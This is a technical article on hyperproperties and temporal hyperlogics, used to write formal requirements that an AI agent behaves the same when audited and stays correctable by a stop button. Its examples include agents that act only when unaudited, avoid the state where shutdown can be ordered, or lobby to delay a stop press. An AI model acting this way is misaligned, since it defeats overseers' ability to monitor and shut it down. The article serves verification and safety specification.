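# For-all-exists requirements and strategic hyperlogics for specifying what an agent would have done

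## Runs, properties that compare runs, and the logic HyperLTL

A hyperproperty is a requirement that relates several possible runs of a system. "The program never crashes" can be checked one run at a time, but "the program would have given the same answer if the password had been different" involves at least two runs, one that happened and one that could have. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes several fields that studied such requirements before they had a common name. Security researchers have asked since 1982 whether the actions of a privileged user change what an ordinary user sees. Engineers call a system robust if a small disturbance cannot push it far from its expected course, and theorists of distributed systems ask what a component can know from what it has observed. The requirement people now place on AI agents, that they act the same way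 whether or not anyone is watching, is also a hyperproperty.

The tools for stating and checking these requirements come mostly from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves statements about mathematical models of systems.

### Systems, runs and temporal operators

The usual model is a finite transition system. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of states, one of them initial, with a transition function that takes the current state and input to the next state, and a labelling that attaches an output to each state. Inputs and outputs consist of atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "a request is present". An infinite sequence of inputs drives the system through an infinite sequence of states, and the run is the record of which propositions are true at each position, starting from 0. Most papers call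 a run a "trace". A program that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever.

Many papers instead use a Kripke structure, which has no separate inputs. Each state has one or more successors, any of which can come next.

An example agent has two states, idle and acting. Its input *l* is true when a request is present, and its output *o*, meaning "the agent acts", is true exactly when the agent is in the acting state. The agent starts idle. From either state, it moves to acting if *l* is true and to idle if *l* is false, so it acts at exactly the positions one step after a request.

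Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs of such a system. It adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- next, written X p: p is true at the following position;
- until, written p U q: q is true now or at some later position, and p is true at every position before that one;
- eventually, written F p: p is true now or at some later position;
- always, written G p: p is true now and at every later position.

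Only next and until are basic, since "eventually p" abbreviates "true until p" and "always p" abbreviates "not eventually not p". A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. The two-state agent satisfies G(l → X o), "always, if a request is present, the agent acts at the next position". It does not satisfy F o, "the agent eventually acts", because it never acts on the run with no requests. The formula ¬o U l also fails on that run, because p U q is true only if q happens at some point, although its English reading, "the agent does not act until there is a request", sounds true of this agent. A weaker operator, W, drops that condition.

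### Why one run is not enough

Suppose the agent also has a secret input *h*, meaning "an audit is under way", and its action *o* must not depend on *h*. An inspector sees a run on which *h* and *o* are both true throughout. An agent that always acts can produce this run, and so can one that copies *h* into *o*.

No test that checks runs one at a time can capture independence from the secret. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), the full version of the 2008 conference paper that coined the term, defines a trace property as a set P of runs. A system satisfies the property if all its runs are in P. Suppose some P captured independence from the secret, and consider systems in which *h* and *o* stay constant throughout a run, so that each run is a pair (h, o). The agent that always acts is independent of the secret, so P must contain its runs (0, 1) and (1, 1). The agent that never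 acts is also independent, so P must contain (0, 0) and (1, 0). P therefore contains all four runs, so the agent that copies the secret, with runs (0, 0) and (1, 1), also satisfies the property even though its action depends on the secret.

Clarkson and Schneider address this by judging whole sets of runs. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, and a system with run set T satisfies H if T is in H. Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, which consists of all subsets of P. Many hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property, including some that don't concern secrets. For example, "the mean response time over all executions is below one second" has none, because whether a slow run is tolerable depends on how fast the others are.

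### Hypersafety and hyperliveness

Trace properties have long been divided into safety and liveness. If a run violates a safety property, some finite beginning of the run already guarantees the violation, whatever happens later. For a liveness property, every finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies the property. Clarkson and Schneider extend both notions to properties of sets of runs.

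A tester can watch the system for as long as she likes and restart it as often as she likes. At any moment, she has seen a finite set M of finite partial runs. A set of runs T extends M if every partial run in M is the beginning of some run in T. T may also contain runs that she has not seen begin.

- H is hypersafety if every T that violates H extends some finite M such that all extensions of M violate H.
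- H is hyperliveness if every finite M has at least one extension that satisfies H.

Observational determinism is the standard example of hypersafety. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, any two runs that start out the same for a public observer must stay indistinguishable to that observer. Two partial runs with the same public start and different public outputs prove that a system violates it, and further testing cannot change that. The bound on mean response time is hyperliveness because, however slow the observed runs were, an unobserved run may contain enough quick responses to bring the mean down. Generalized noninterference, which requires every secret input sequence to be compatible with every publicly observable behaviour, is also hyperliveness.

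Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety and a hyperliveness property, and only the trivial requirement that permits every system is both.

Developing a system by narrowing down its behaviour removes runs. This never breaks a hypersafety property, but it can break other properties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit on any run. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they are independent of the secret. An implementation that always outputs the secret has only runs that the original system allowed, but its output reveals the secret.

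### HyperLTL

A definition by sets of sets says what a requirement is, but nobody can type it into a verification tool. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL for this purpose. It is LTL with names for runs and with quantifiers over runs in front:

φ ::= ∃π. φ | ∀π. φ | ψ

ψ ::= a_π | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

The variable π stands for a run, and a_π means "proposition *a* is true on run π". The other connectives and the operators F and G are abbreviations, as in LTL. All quantifiers come at the front of the formula, and the quantifier-free part that follows, ψ, is its body.

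To evaluate a formula on a set of runs T, one keeps an assignment from variables to runs and works inwards:

- ∃π. φ is true if T contains some run for which φ is true once π stands for that run; ∀π. φ is true if this works for every run in T.
- a_π is true at position i if *a* is true at position i of the run that π stands for.
- X ψ is true at position i if ψ is true at position i + 1.
- ψ₁ U ψ₂ is true at position i if ψ₂ is true at some position k ≥ i and ψ₁ is true at every position from i up to but not including k.

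"Not" and "or" have their usual meanings, and evaluation of the body starts at position 0. Two features of this definition matter for counterfactual requirements. First, the runs advance in step, so the formula always compares position i of one run with position i of another. Second, the quantifiers range only over the runs of the given system, so what the agent "could have done" depends only on the model.

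Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, write observational determinism like this, with *l* for the public input and *o* for the public output:

∀π. ∀π′. G(l_π ↔ l_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

The formula means that for all runs π and π′, if they have the same public input at every position, they also have the same public output at every position. The secret *h* does not appear in the formula, so it may differ between the two runs, and the output must still agree.

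Suppose the two-state agent now acts on a request only if no audit is under way, so that it moves to the acting state when *l* is true and *h* is false. Two of its runs, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *l* on both runs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *h* on run A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *o* on run A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *h* on run B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *o* on run B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

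Let π stand for A and π′ for B. The public inputs agree everywhere, so the left side of the arrow is true. The outputs agree at positions 0 and 1 but differ at position 2 because of the audit at position 1 of run B, so the right side is false. One such pair refutes a "for all, for all" formula, so the agent fails.

If the formula for observational determinism used the same variable for both runs, it would be trivially true, since every run agrees with itself. *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a test for formulas with only "for all" quantifiers. The test replaces all of a formula's run variables with a single one. If the result is not equivalent to the original, then no formula with one "for all" quantifier is. Observational determinism fails this test, so no LTL formula expresses it.

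Papers differ on where the public inputs have to agree. Clarkson and colleagues, and Finkbeiner in his overview, compare them only at position 0. This suits a program that reads its input once and then computes, but it is too strict for an agent that receives requests throughout its run. Even the original two-state agent, which has no secret input, would fail this requirement, because a request at position 1 changes what it does at position 2.

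Strictly speaking, the formula above is not hypersafety, because it compares the inputs along the whole run. The outputs of A and B already differ by position 2, but their public inputs could still diverge at position 10, and then the pair would not violate the formula. Finkbeiner and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the outputs to agree up to and including the first position at which the inputs differ. The two forms are equivalent for any system that accepts every input at every step, because any two partial runs can then continue with equal public inputs.

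### The order of the quantifiers, and strategies

Observational determinism uses "for all" twice. Once a formula mixes "for all" with "exists", the order matters. Consider an agent with only two runs: on one it acts at every position, on the other it never acts. The formula

∀π. ∃π′. G(o_π ↔ ¬o_π′)

says that every run has an opposite, and it is true, since each of the two runs is the opposite of the other. Swap the quantifiers:

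∃π′. ∀π. G(o_π ↔ ¬o_π′)

Now the formula is false, because a single run would have to be the opposite of all runs, including itself. In the "for all, exists" order, the matching run may depend on the given run, while in the "exists, for all" order the same run must match every run. Some requirements need the "exists, for all" order. Beutner and Finkbeiner use it to state that on some run an observer knows a certain fact: there exists a run such that, on all runs that look the same to the observer, the fact holds.

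A true "for all, exists" formula therefore comes with a function, called a Skolem function, that maps each given run to a matching run. Winter and Zimmermann (2024), in *Tracy, Traces, and Transducers*, treat such functions as explanations of why a system satisfies a formula. Even the first step of the matching run can depend on the whole given run, including its infinite future.

A strategy has less information, because it is a function from finite histories to next moves and must pick each step based only on what has happened so far. An agent is a strategy in this sense, since it maps the inputs received so far to an output. A strategy can also build the matching run step by step while the given run unfolds. *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (2021) presents the logic HyperATL*, which has quantifiers that require such a strategy to exist.

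If a strategy for building matching runs exists, then the "for all, exists" formula is true. The converse fails, as Coenen and colleagues show with a very small example. Let a system be able to produce any sequence of *a* and not-*a*, and consider

∀π. ∃π′. (X a_π) ↔ a_π′

The matching run must have the same value at position 0 as the given run has at position 1. Such a run always exists, because the system can produce every sequence. But a strategy must choose the matching run's value at position 0 before the given run reaches position 1, and whichever value it chooses, the given run can then take a different one.

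A delay of one step would cure this example. Winter and Zimmermann give one that no delay cures. Every run of their system starts without *a*, after which anything may follow, and the formula is

∀π. ∃π′. (F a_π) ↔ (X a_π′)

Position 1 of the matching run must now show whether *a* ever occurs on the given run. Again, a matching run always exists. Suppose a program reads the given run from left to right and writes the matching run as it goes. If it writes position 1 after a finite stretch without an *a*, the rest of the given run can make that value wrong. If it waits until it has read an *a*, it never writes position 1 when the given run has no *a*.

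## Writing a counterfactual requirement as a formula

The sentence "the agent would have done the same if nobody had been watching" leaves several things open. On the alternative run the agent might receive the same requests or different ones, and "nobody watching" might mean at this moment or ever. A formula has to settle these points, and it helps to take them in a fixed order:

1. List what the alternative run must share with the actual run, what must differ, and what the requirement compares.
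2. Choose the quantifiers. Decide whether one suitable alternative run is enough or all of them count, and whether to choose the alternative once per run or afresh at every moment.
3. Write the body.
4. Evaluate the formula on a small system that plainly breaks the requirement. If the formula comes out true, it is wrong.

The test on a bad system is worth doing because most of the wrong formulas below look reasonable until one tries them.

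### Conduct that does not depend on a monitoring flag

Take the agent from the previous section, with requests *l*, a secret input *h* meaning "an audit is under way", and an output *o* meaning "the agent acts". The requirement is that the agent acts the same whether or not there is an audit. The two runs share their requests and differ in their audits, and the formula compares their actions. One way to make the difference precise is to remove the audits altogether:

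∀π. ∃π′. G ¬h_π′ ∧ G(l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

For every run, there must be a run with the same requests and actions but no audits. Clarkson and colleagues use the same form to write noninference, a variant of the security policy noninterference. Noninference requires that whatever a public observer sees could also have happened with no secret input.

The agent that acts on a request only if no audit is under way correctly fails this formula. In run B of the earlier table, an audit at position 1 keeps the agent idle at position 2. In run A, the only run with the same requests and no audits, the agent acts at position 2.

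An agent with some freedom of choice can satisfy the formula and still act only when nobody is auditing, which the requirement should rule out. One such agent always stays idle after a step with an audit and may act or stay idle after a step without one. Deleting the audits from any of its runs still gives a possible run. A run without audits matches itself, so the formula places no constraint on what the agent does when nobody is auditing.

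Replacing G ¬h_π′ with G(h_π′ ↔ ¬h_π) repairs this. The match must now have audits exactly where the actual run has none, and an unaudited run on which the agent acts has no audited counterpart. But the new formula wrongly passes an agent that acts for one step whenever the flag has just changed. Flipping the flag throughout a run doesn't alter when it changes, so the agent passes even though its actions reveal the start and end of every audit. The version with G ¬h_π′ does reject this agent. Generalized noninterference closes both gaps by requiring, for each run of the system, a match with the same audits as that run.

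### "And" after "exists", "if" after "for all"

In English the requirement contains an "if": if there had been no audits and the same requests, the agent would have acted the same. That suggests an implication:

∀π. ∃π′. (G ¬h_π′ ∧ G(l_π ↔ l_π′)) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

Every system satisfies this formula. If the system has any run with an audit, take that run as π′. The premise is then false, so the implication is true. If no run has an audit, take π itself as π′, and both sides are true. The "exists" quantifier was meant to require a matching run, but a run that doesn't match also makes the implication true.

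The conditions that pick out the alternative run must be conjuncts after "exists" and a premise after "for all". Using conjuncts after "for all" is the easier mistake to notice. The formula ∀π. ∀π′. G(l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ G(o_π ↔ o_π′) requires all runs to have the same requests, so it fails for any agent that can receive two different request sequences.

A condition on the actual run alone can stay a premise even after "exists", because the choice of π′ doesn't affect whether it is true. For example, F h_π → (…), with the conjuncts inside the brackets, requires a match only for runs that contain an audit.

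### When "for all" can replace "exists"

For many agents one can avoid "exists" altogether. Three conditions together are enough:

- the system is deterministic, so each input sequence produces at most one run;
- the system is input-total, so each input sequence produces at least one run;
- the formula fixes every input of the alternative run at every position.

Exactly one run then has the required inputs. If some run with those inputs shows the right actions, all of them do, and the monitoring formula is equivalent to

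∀π. ∀π′. (G ¬h_π′ ∧ G(l_π ↔ l_π′)) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

*Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues, 2022) analyses systems that are deterministic and input-total by definition. Two runs are enough to refute the formula, as runs A and B in the earlier table do, and an engineer can compare them to look for the cause.

With "exists" there is no such pair to inspect. A model checker can return the run that has no match, but showing that no match exists requires a proof about the whole system. Coenen and colleagues therefore restrict their explanations to the runs that instantiate the leading "for all" quantifiers. This difficulty is a good practical reason to use the "for all" form whenever the three conditions hold.

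If one of these conditions fails, the two formulas can have different truth values. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at each step and ignores audits. The "exists" formula is true, since any sequence of tosses could also have come up without audits. The "for all" formula is false, since two runs with the same requests can have different tosses. If instead the model contains no run without audits, because its builder forgot to let the audit flag be false, the "for all" formula is true because there are no runs to compare, and the "exists" formula is false.

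When a formula leaves some inputs open, a claim about some runs can differ from a claim about all runs, even if the system is deterministic. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Moshe, 2026) gives an example of a system that hands out a resource to two users, but once user 1 has made a request, user 2 never gets access again. A request by user 1 at position 0 is what Frenkel and Moshe call a sufficient reason for user 2's exclusion, because user 2 gets no access on any run with that input, whatever the other inputs are. If user 2 makes a request at position 0, user 2 gets access on some runs but not on others, where user 1 makes a request at the same time.

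### A stop button that keeps working

Audits are one thing an agent should ignore. A stop signal is something it should obey, and the best-known list of requirements comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they study the small case of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximizes a utility function U, which should meet five desiderata:

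1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximizes U_N, the programmers' first attempt at stating their own goals.

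All of these concern the agent's incentives, whereas a formula about runs describes its conduct. An agent that lacks the means to resist shutdown, but would resist if it had them, satisfies every formula below. Soares and his co-authors think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot. Later restatements focus more on conduct. Nayebi (2026) paraphrases the first desideratum as "Shutdown when asked", and the philosopher Thornley describes the problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently.

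Let *b* mean that someone has pressed the stop button, at this position or earlier, so that *b* stays true once it is true. Shutdown when asked is then

∀π. G(b_π → X ¬o_π)

This is ordinary LTL, since it concerns one run at a time. Desideratum 4 needs no new formula as long as *o* covers the actions of anything the agent has built. Desideratum 5 differs because it requires the highest expected utility, which depends on how probable runs are as well as which runs are possible.

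The formula above can be true of a system known to be bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent hard-coded to obey every shutdown instruction. There is a 10 per cent chance that its reward function contains a sign error, in which case the agent avoids the state in which a human could give the instruction. Because no instruction ever arrives, the agent never disobeys one, and the formula is true.

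The missing requirement is that a press remains possible at every moment. An obvious attempt in HyperLTL is

∀π. ∃π′. G X b_π′

This is far too weak. HyperLTL picks π′ once, for the whole run, so a single run on which someone presses the button at position 1 satisfies the body. The agent may cover the button at position 2 on every other run. What the requirement needs is a quantifier under "always", so that there can be a new alternative at each position:

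∀π. G ∃π′. X b_π′

The condition is that at every moment of every run, there is some continuation in which the button is pressed no later than the next position. Carey's agent fails this condition as soon as it has taken the detour.

No HyperLTL formula is equivalent to the formula with the quantifier under "always". Consider a system that consists only of a button, which starts unpressed and which someone may press at any later step. A second system adds a hidden state in which the button is covered, with the same label as "not pressed yet". The system can enter this state at any time before a press and never leaves it. Both systems have the same set of runs, because a run on which the button is covered has the same labels as a run on which nobody presses it. The truth of a HyperLTL formula depends only on the set of runs, so every HyperLTL formula has the same value on both systems. But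 the formula with the quantifier under "always" is true of the first system and false of the second.

Formulas of this shape belong to HyperCTL*, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced together with HyperLTL and which allows quantifiers anywhere in a formula. A quantifier under a temporal operator ranges over the paths that start in the current state of the most recently chosen run. *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, 2014) gives an equivalent reading that suits counterfactuals well, in which the alternative run shares the current run's past up to and including the present position and is free after that. In a Kripke structure, the current state fixes everything true at the current position, so the two runs can first differ at the next position, which is why the formula has an X.

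The stop-button formula can be written in an older logic, CTL*, because it never compares π with π′. The CTL* quantifiers A and E mean "on all continuations" and "on some continuation", and the formula becomes A G E X b. Each new quantifier in CTL* replaces the previous run with a new one, so no part of a formula can refer to both. Bozzelli and colleagues state that CTL* is exactly HyperCTL* with a single run variable. So if all the run variables in a formula can be renamed to π without changing its meaning, CTL* and older tools are enough.

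The monitoring flag gives a case where it does not. Suppose the requirement is that at every moment, one unexpected audit would have made no difference:

∀π. G ∃π′. X( (h_π ↔ ¬h_π′) ∧ X G(h_π ↔ h_π′) ∧ G(l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ G(o_π ↔ o_π′) )

The alternative run has the same past as the actual run, flips the flag at the next position only, and afterwards has the same audits, requests and actions. The formula requires a new alternative at each moment and compares two runs, so it needs HyperCTL*.

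Midway through a run, even a HyperCTL* formula cannot freely quantify over alternative runs with a different past. The requirement "At every moment, the public record so far would have looked the same if no audit had ever taken place" needs such an alternative. To express requirements of this kind, Bozzelli and colleagues add a quantifier over all runs from the initial state and operators that refer to earlier positions.

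The stop button needs the branching formula, A G E X b, only if *b* means that the signal arrives. Covering the button then makes *b* impossible, which the plain LTL formula does not detect, so checking only the LTL formula is dangerous. If *b* instead means that a hand pushes the button, the model can be input-total, since a hand can push at any step. The LTL formula is then enough, because a covered button shows up as a push after which the agent keeps acting.

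### Influence on whether the signal is given

An agent can obey the stop button, leave it uncovered and still try to influence the people who press it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Each petrol car adds 2 to the agent's utility until the public presses a "stop petrol cars" button, and subtracts 2 afterwards. Each electric car always adds 1. The agent can spend a tenth of its production on lobbying for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps. After a press, the agent switches to electric cars at once, so it passes the stop-button test. But it lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect, and if each attempt delays the press by 1.5 steps or more, people never press the button within the 25 steps.

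To exclude this, the formula must vary the agent's conduct and compare the button, the reverse of what the monitoring formula does. That creates a problem with the model. HyperLTL quantifiers range only over the system's own runs, and a model of an agent that always lobbies contains no run on which it refrains. The model therefore has to include the agent's other options. Let *a* mean that the agent makes the move its actual policy picks, *n* that it isn't lobbying, and *e* stand for events outside its control:

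∀π. ∃π′. G a_π → (G n_π′ ∧ G(e_π ↔ e_π′) ∧ G(b_π ↔ b_π′))

For every run of the actual policy, there must be a run without lobbying that has the same outside events and the same timing of the press. The model must also fix how the overseer reacts on this alternative run. The factory agent fails the requirement because the press comes late or never on its runs, but after six steps on every run without lobbying.

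The last conjunct combines two desiderata. G(b_π′ → b_π) rules out preventing or delaying a press, and G(b_π → b_π′) rules out causing or hastening one. Small changes to the rewards can cause either failure. In Holtman's simulations at one level of lobbying power, the agent stops lobbying if an electric car earns exactly 2 after the press. With 1.5 it lobbies to delay the press, and with 2.5 it lobbies to hasten it. Soares and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their model. If the utility of shutting down is too low, the agent prefers an otherwise worse action that makes a press less likely, and if it is too high, one that makes a press more likely.

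The formula can be too strict, depending on *n*. An agent that takes extra care to make its subagents safe may reassure its programmers and so make a press less likely, but Soares and colleagues don't count this as manipulation. *Human Control* (2023), which defines the related notion of shutdown instructability, likewise describes corrigibility as following the overseer's instructions without "inappropriately influencing them". The logic doesn't define which influence is inappropriate, so whoever writes the model decides that by choosing which actions make *n* false.

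The formula can also be too weak. Suppose the public reacts to the cars as well as to the lobbying, and the agent lobbies and gets a late press. There may be a run without lobbying on which it builds electric cars for a while, annoys nobody, and gets an equally late press. That run is a match, so the formula accepts the lobbying. Requiring the runs to share production figures as well would not work, because the factory makes one car fewer in each step of lobbying, so no run without lobbying has exactly the same figures. The alternative run should be as similar as possible to the actual one, which is a different requirement from sharing a fixed list of features.

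### "Might", "would" and the closest runs

David Lewis's account of counterfactuals is based on similarity between worlds. Roughly, "if P had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true if Q holds in all the closest worlds where P holds, and the "might" version is true if Q holds in some of them. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) applies this account to runs.

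They measure closeness by which propositions change. Fix a set X of propositions that matter for similarity. A run π₂ is at least as close to π as π₁ is, written π₂ ≤_π π₁, if π₂ agrees with π wherever π₁ does:

G ⋀_{x∈X} ((x_π ↔ x_π₁) → (x_π ↔ x_π₂))

"All the closest runs" doesn't work as a definition yet, because there may be no closest runs. Suppose an agent acts at every position, and we ask what would have happened if it had at some point stopped for good. A run on which it stops at position 10 is closer to the actual run than one on which it stops at position 5, a run on which it stops at position 20 is closer still, and so on without end. Lewis's truth condition handles this by using a threshold. It holds if either no run satisfies P, or there is a run π₁ that satisfies P such that every P-satisfying run at least as close as π₁ also satisfies Q.

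A requirement on a system should hold whichever run is the actual one, so "for all π" goes in front. Moving the other quantifiers forward gives

∀π. ∃π₁. ∀π₂. P_π₂ → (P_π₁ ∧ (π₂ ≤_π π₁ → Q_π₂))

If no run satisfies P, the premise P_π₂ is always false and the formula is true, as Lewis's semantics requires. If some run satisfies P, then π₂ can be that run, so the formula requires π₁ to satisfy P as well. Although the implication comes after an "exists", the choice of π₁ cannot make its premise false, because the premise concerns only π₂. The formula for "would" therefore has the form "for all, exists, for all", with one more quantifier alternation than the formulas so far.

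This works as long as any two runs are comparable in closeness, but under the definition above they often are not. For example, a run that changes only position 1 is neither closer nor less close than one that changes only position 3. Finkbeiner and Siber illustrate the problem with an elevator that shuttles between the bottom and middle floors of a three-floor building. The sentence "if it had moved up twice in a row, it would have been at the top two steps after the start" should be false, since the double move could have come on the second trip. But the threshold condition requires only one suitable π₁, and the run with the double move at the start qualifies because no other run with a double move is as close as that one. The sentence is therefore true under the condition.

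Their repair, which they call "Universal Would", demands a threshold below every run that satisfies P:

∀π. ∀π₁. ∃π₂. ∀π₃. P_π₁ → (P_π₂ ∧ π₂ ≤_π π₁ ∧ ((P_π₃ ∧ π₃ ≤_π π₂) → Q_π₃))

The formula has one more quantifier but no more alternations, because the two leading "for all" quantifiers are adjacent, so there is little reason to use the unrepaired version for a requirement on a system. "Might" also needs a repair, which adds two alternations. Lewis's condition requires that some run satisfy P and that, for every run that does, some run at least as close satisfy both P and Q. With "for all π" in front, this is still a "for all, exists" formula. It is too strict when runs are incomparable. The elevator "might" have been at the top two steps after the start, but the condition fails because no run satisfying both P and Q is at least as close as the run with the later double move. The repaired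 version requires a run satisfying P such that, for every run satisfying P that is at least as close, there is a run at least as close as that one satisfying both P and Q. Its prefix is "for all, exists, for all, exists".

If P fixes every proposition in X, all runs that satisfy P are equally close, so the formula doesn't need to compare their similarity. "Might" becomes ∀π. ∃π′. P_π′ ∧ Q_π′, and "would" becomes ∀π. ∀π′. P_π′ → Q_π′. The monitoring formulas are of this kind, with requests and audits in X. The "exists" version means that the agent might have acted the same without the audits, and the "for all" version means that it would have.

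For the car factory, P does not fix everything, so the longer formula is worth using. Let P be G n, let Q be G(b_π ↔ b_π₃), and let X contain the production figures and the outside events. The run without lobbying on which the agent also switched to electric cars no longer helps, because a run whose production is more like that of the actual run is closer. X must not contain *b*, because otherwise a run would count as closer just for having the press at the same time, which is what Q tests.

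The hyperlogic version here goes beyond what Finkbeiner and Siber define. In their logic, P and Q each describe the alternative run on its own, so Q cannot express "at the same time as on the actual run". Their formulas are also true or false of a single given run, and the alternatives come from a separately specified set. That set may include runs the system cannot produce, so the model of the agent need not include its unused options. They prove that the truth of such a formula is decidable on any run that ends in a repeating loop, if one temporal formula describes the set of alternatives and another describes the similarity relation. They leave open what a counterfactual should mean for a whole system. It could mean that the single-run condition holds on every run, as the leading ∀π requires here, or it could be a comparison between different versions of the system.

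## Generalized noninterference and why finite tests cannot refute it

Two of the formulas above for an agent that ignores audits each let a bad agent through. Generalized noninterference (GNI) rejects both agents, because it combines two runs instead of editing one. With *h* for the secret input, *l* for the public input and *o* for the public output, Finkbeiner writes it as

∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G( (h_π ↔ h_π″) ∧ (l_π′ ↔ l_π″) ∧ (o_π′ ↔ o_π″) )

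For every pair of runs π and π′, the system must have a third run with the secret inputs (audits) of π and the public record (requests and actions) of π′. Someone who sees only the public record therefore cannot rule out any sequence of audits that the system can receive.

Leaving out a conjunct shows what it does:

- Without the conjunct for *h*, π′ itself can serve as π″, so every system passes.
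- Without the conjunct for *o*, the formula says only that the audits of one run can occur together with the requests of another. Every input-total system passes, even one that copies *h* into *o*.
- Without the conjunct for *l*, an agent passes if it acts exactly when one of *l* and *h* is true and the other is false. For any audits and any actions, some sequence of requests fits. But anyone who sees both the requests and the actions can work out the audits.

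The first bad agent always stays idle after an audited step and may act after an unaudited one. It violates GNI when π is a run with an audit at every step and π′ is a run on which the agent acts. The second agent acts whenever the audit flag has just changed. It violates GNI when π is a run without audits and π′ is a run on which the flag changes. An agent that ignores audits and tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to act satisfies GNI.

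Checking GNI is informative only if the model allows the right inputs. If the audit flag never varies in the model, all runs have the same secrets, so π′ itself is the required third run and GNI holds for every agent. If audits in the model never coincide with requests, GNI fails for any agent that can receive both, because no run combines an audit from π with a request from π′ at the same step. An input-total model avoids both problems.

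### From deleting secrets to replacing them

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982 for deterministic systems. Their definition requires that removing the commands of high-clearance users does not change what low-clearance users observe. Clarkson and Schneider express this as a hyperproperty of deterministic state machines, which requires that for every run there is a run with no secret inputs and the same public events.

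On a deterministic, input-total system, deleting the secrets is as good a test as replacing them. If deleting the audits never changes the actions, then any two runs with the same requests have the same actions as the audit-free run, and so the same actions as each other. This argument fails for nondeterministic systems, because the audit-free requests may allow several sequences of actions, and an audit may remove some of them.

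Daryl McCullough extended noninterference to nondeterministic systems. Clarkson and Schneider credit his 1987 paper, while others cite McCullough (1988), *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. John McLean reformulated McCullough's condition as the version with three runs, which requires an "interleaved" run with the secret inputs of one run and the public events of another.

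Observational determinism would also exclude any influence of the secret, but it forbids all other variation in the output too. Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons to allow some variation. A scheduler may vary the order of events without access to any secret, and designers often use nondeterminism to represent probabilities they don't know. In *HyperATL*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) interpret GNI to mean that nondeterminism alone explains the output, though they also define stricter, strategic versions that limit what the choice of the matching run may depend on.

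Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, show the difference with a system for managing conference submissions. One reviewer sees the reviews and decisions for the articles assigned to him, and everything about the other articles is secret. The editor's rule for making decisions determines which requirements hold:

| The editor's decision on an article | Observational determinism | GNI |
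|---|---|---|
| The most favourable recommendation for that article | holds | holds |
| Any recommendation for that article | fails | holds |
| Any recommendation for any article | fails | fails |

Under the second rule, an article with one "accept" and one "major revision" can get either decision, so two runs with the same public inputs can differ. But the secret reviews don't affect the decision. Under the third rule, the editor may accept an article that none of its own reviewers wanted to accept, but only if a review of some other article was "accept". If all the other articles are secret, this decision cannot occur in a run where every secret review is "reject".

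GNI is seriously limited because it depends only on which runs are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose an agent acts with probability 99 per cent at an unaudited step and 1 per cent at an audited one. Every sequence of actions is possible with every sequence of audits, so GNI holds. Yet an inspector who knows these probabilities can guess almost perfectly from the agent's actions which steps were audited.

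### Removing nondeterminism can break it

An agent runs for two steps with no public input. Each step has a one-bit secret *h*, which is 1 if there is an audit, and a one-bit output *o*, which is 1 if the agent acts. A run is written as its two secret values followed by its two outputs, so 01/11 has an audit at the second step only and an action at both. There are four secret sequences and four output sequences, so 16 runs are conceivable.

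If all 16 runs are possible, GNI holds, because for each of the 16 × 16 = 256 ways to choose π and π′, the combined run is one of the 16.

Now keep only the four runs on which *o* equals *h*. That leaves 16 pairs, and each cell of this table shows the run that GNI requires for one of them:

| | π′ = 00/00 | π′ = 01/01 | π′ = 10/10 | π′ = 11/11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **π = 00/00** | 00/00 | 00/01, missing | 00/10, missing | 00/11, missing |
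| **π = 01/01** | 01/00, missing | 01/01 | 01/10, missing | 01/11, missing |
| **π = 10/10** | 10/00, missing | 10/01, missing | 10/10 | 10/11, missing |
| **π = 11/11** | 11/00, missing | 11/01, missing | 11/10, missing | 11/11 |

Twelve of the 16 pairs have no match. The larger system can do everything the smaller one does, but the smaller one reveals every audit.

This is a problem for anyone who verifies a design first and fills in the details later. If the design lets the agent act or stay idle at each step, a programmer has to choose between them, and a program that acts exactly when there is an audit still fits the design. Fixing a scheduler or replacing a random choice with a rule can cause the same problem.

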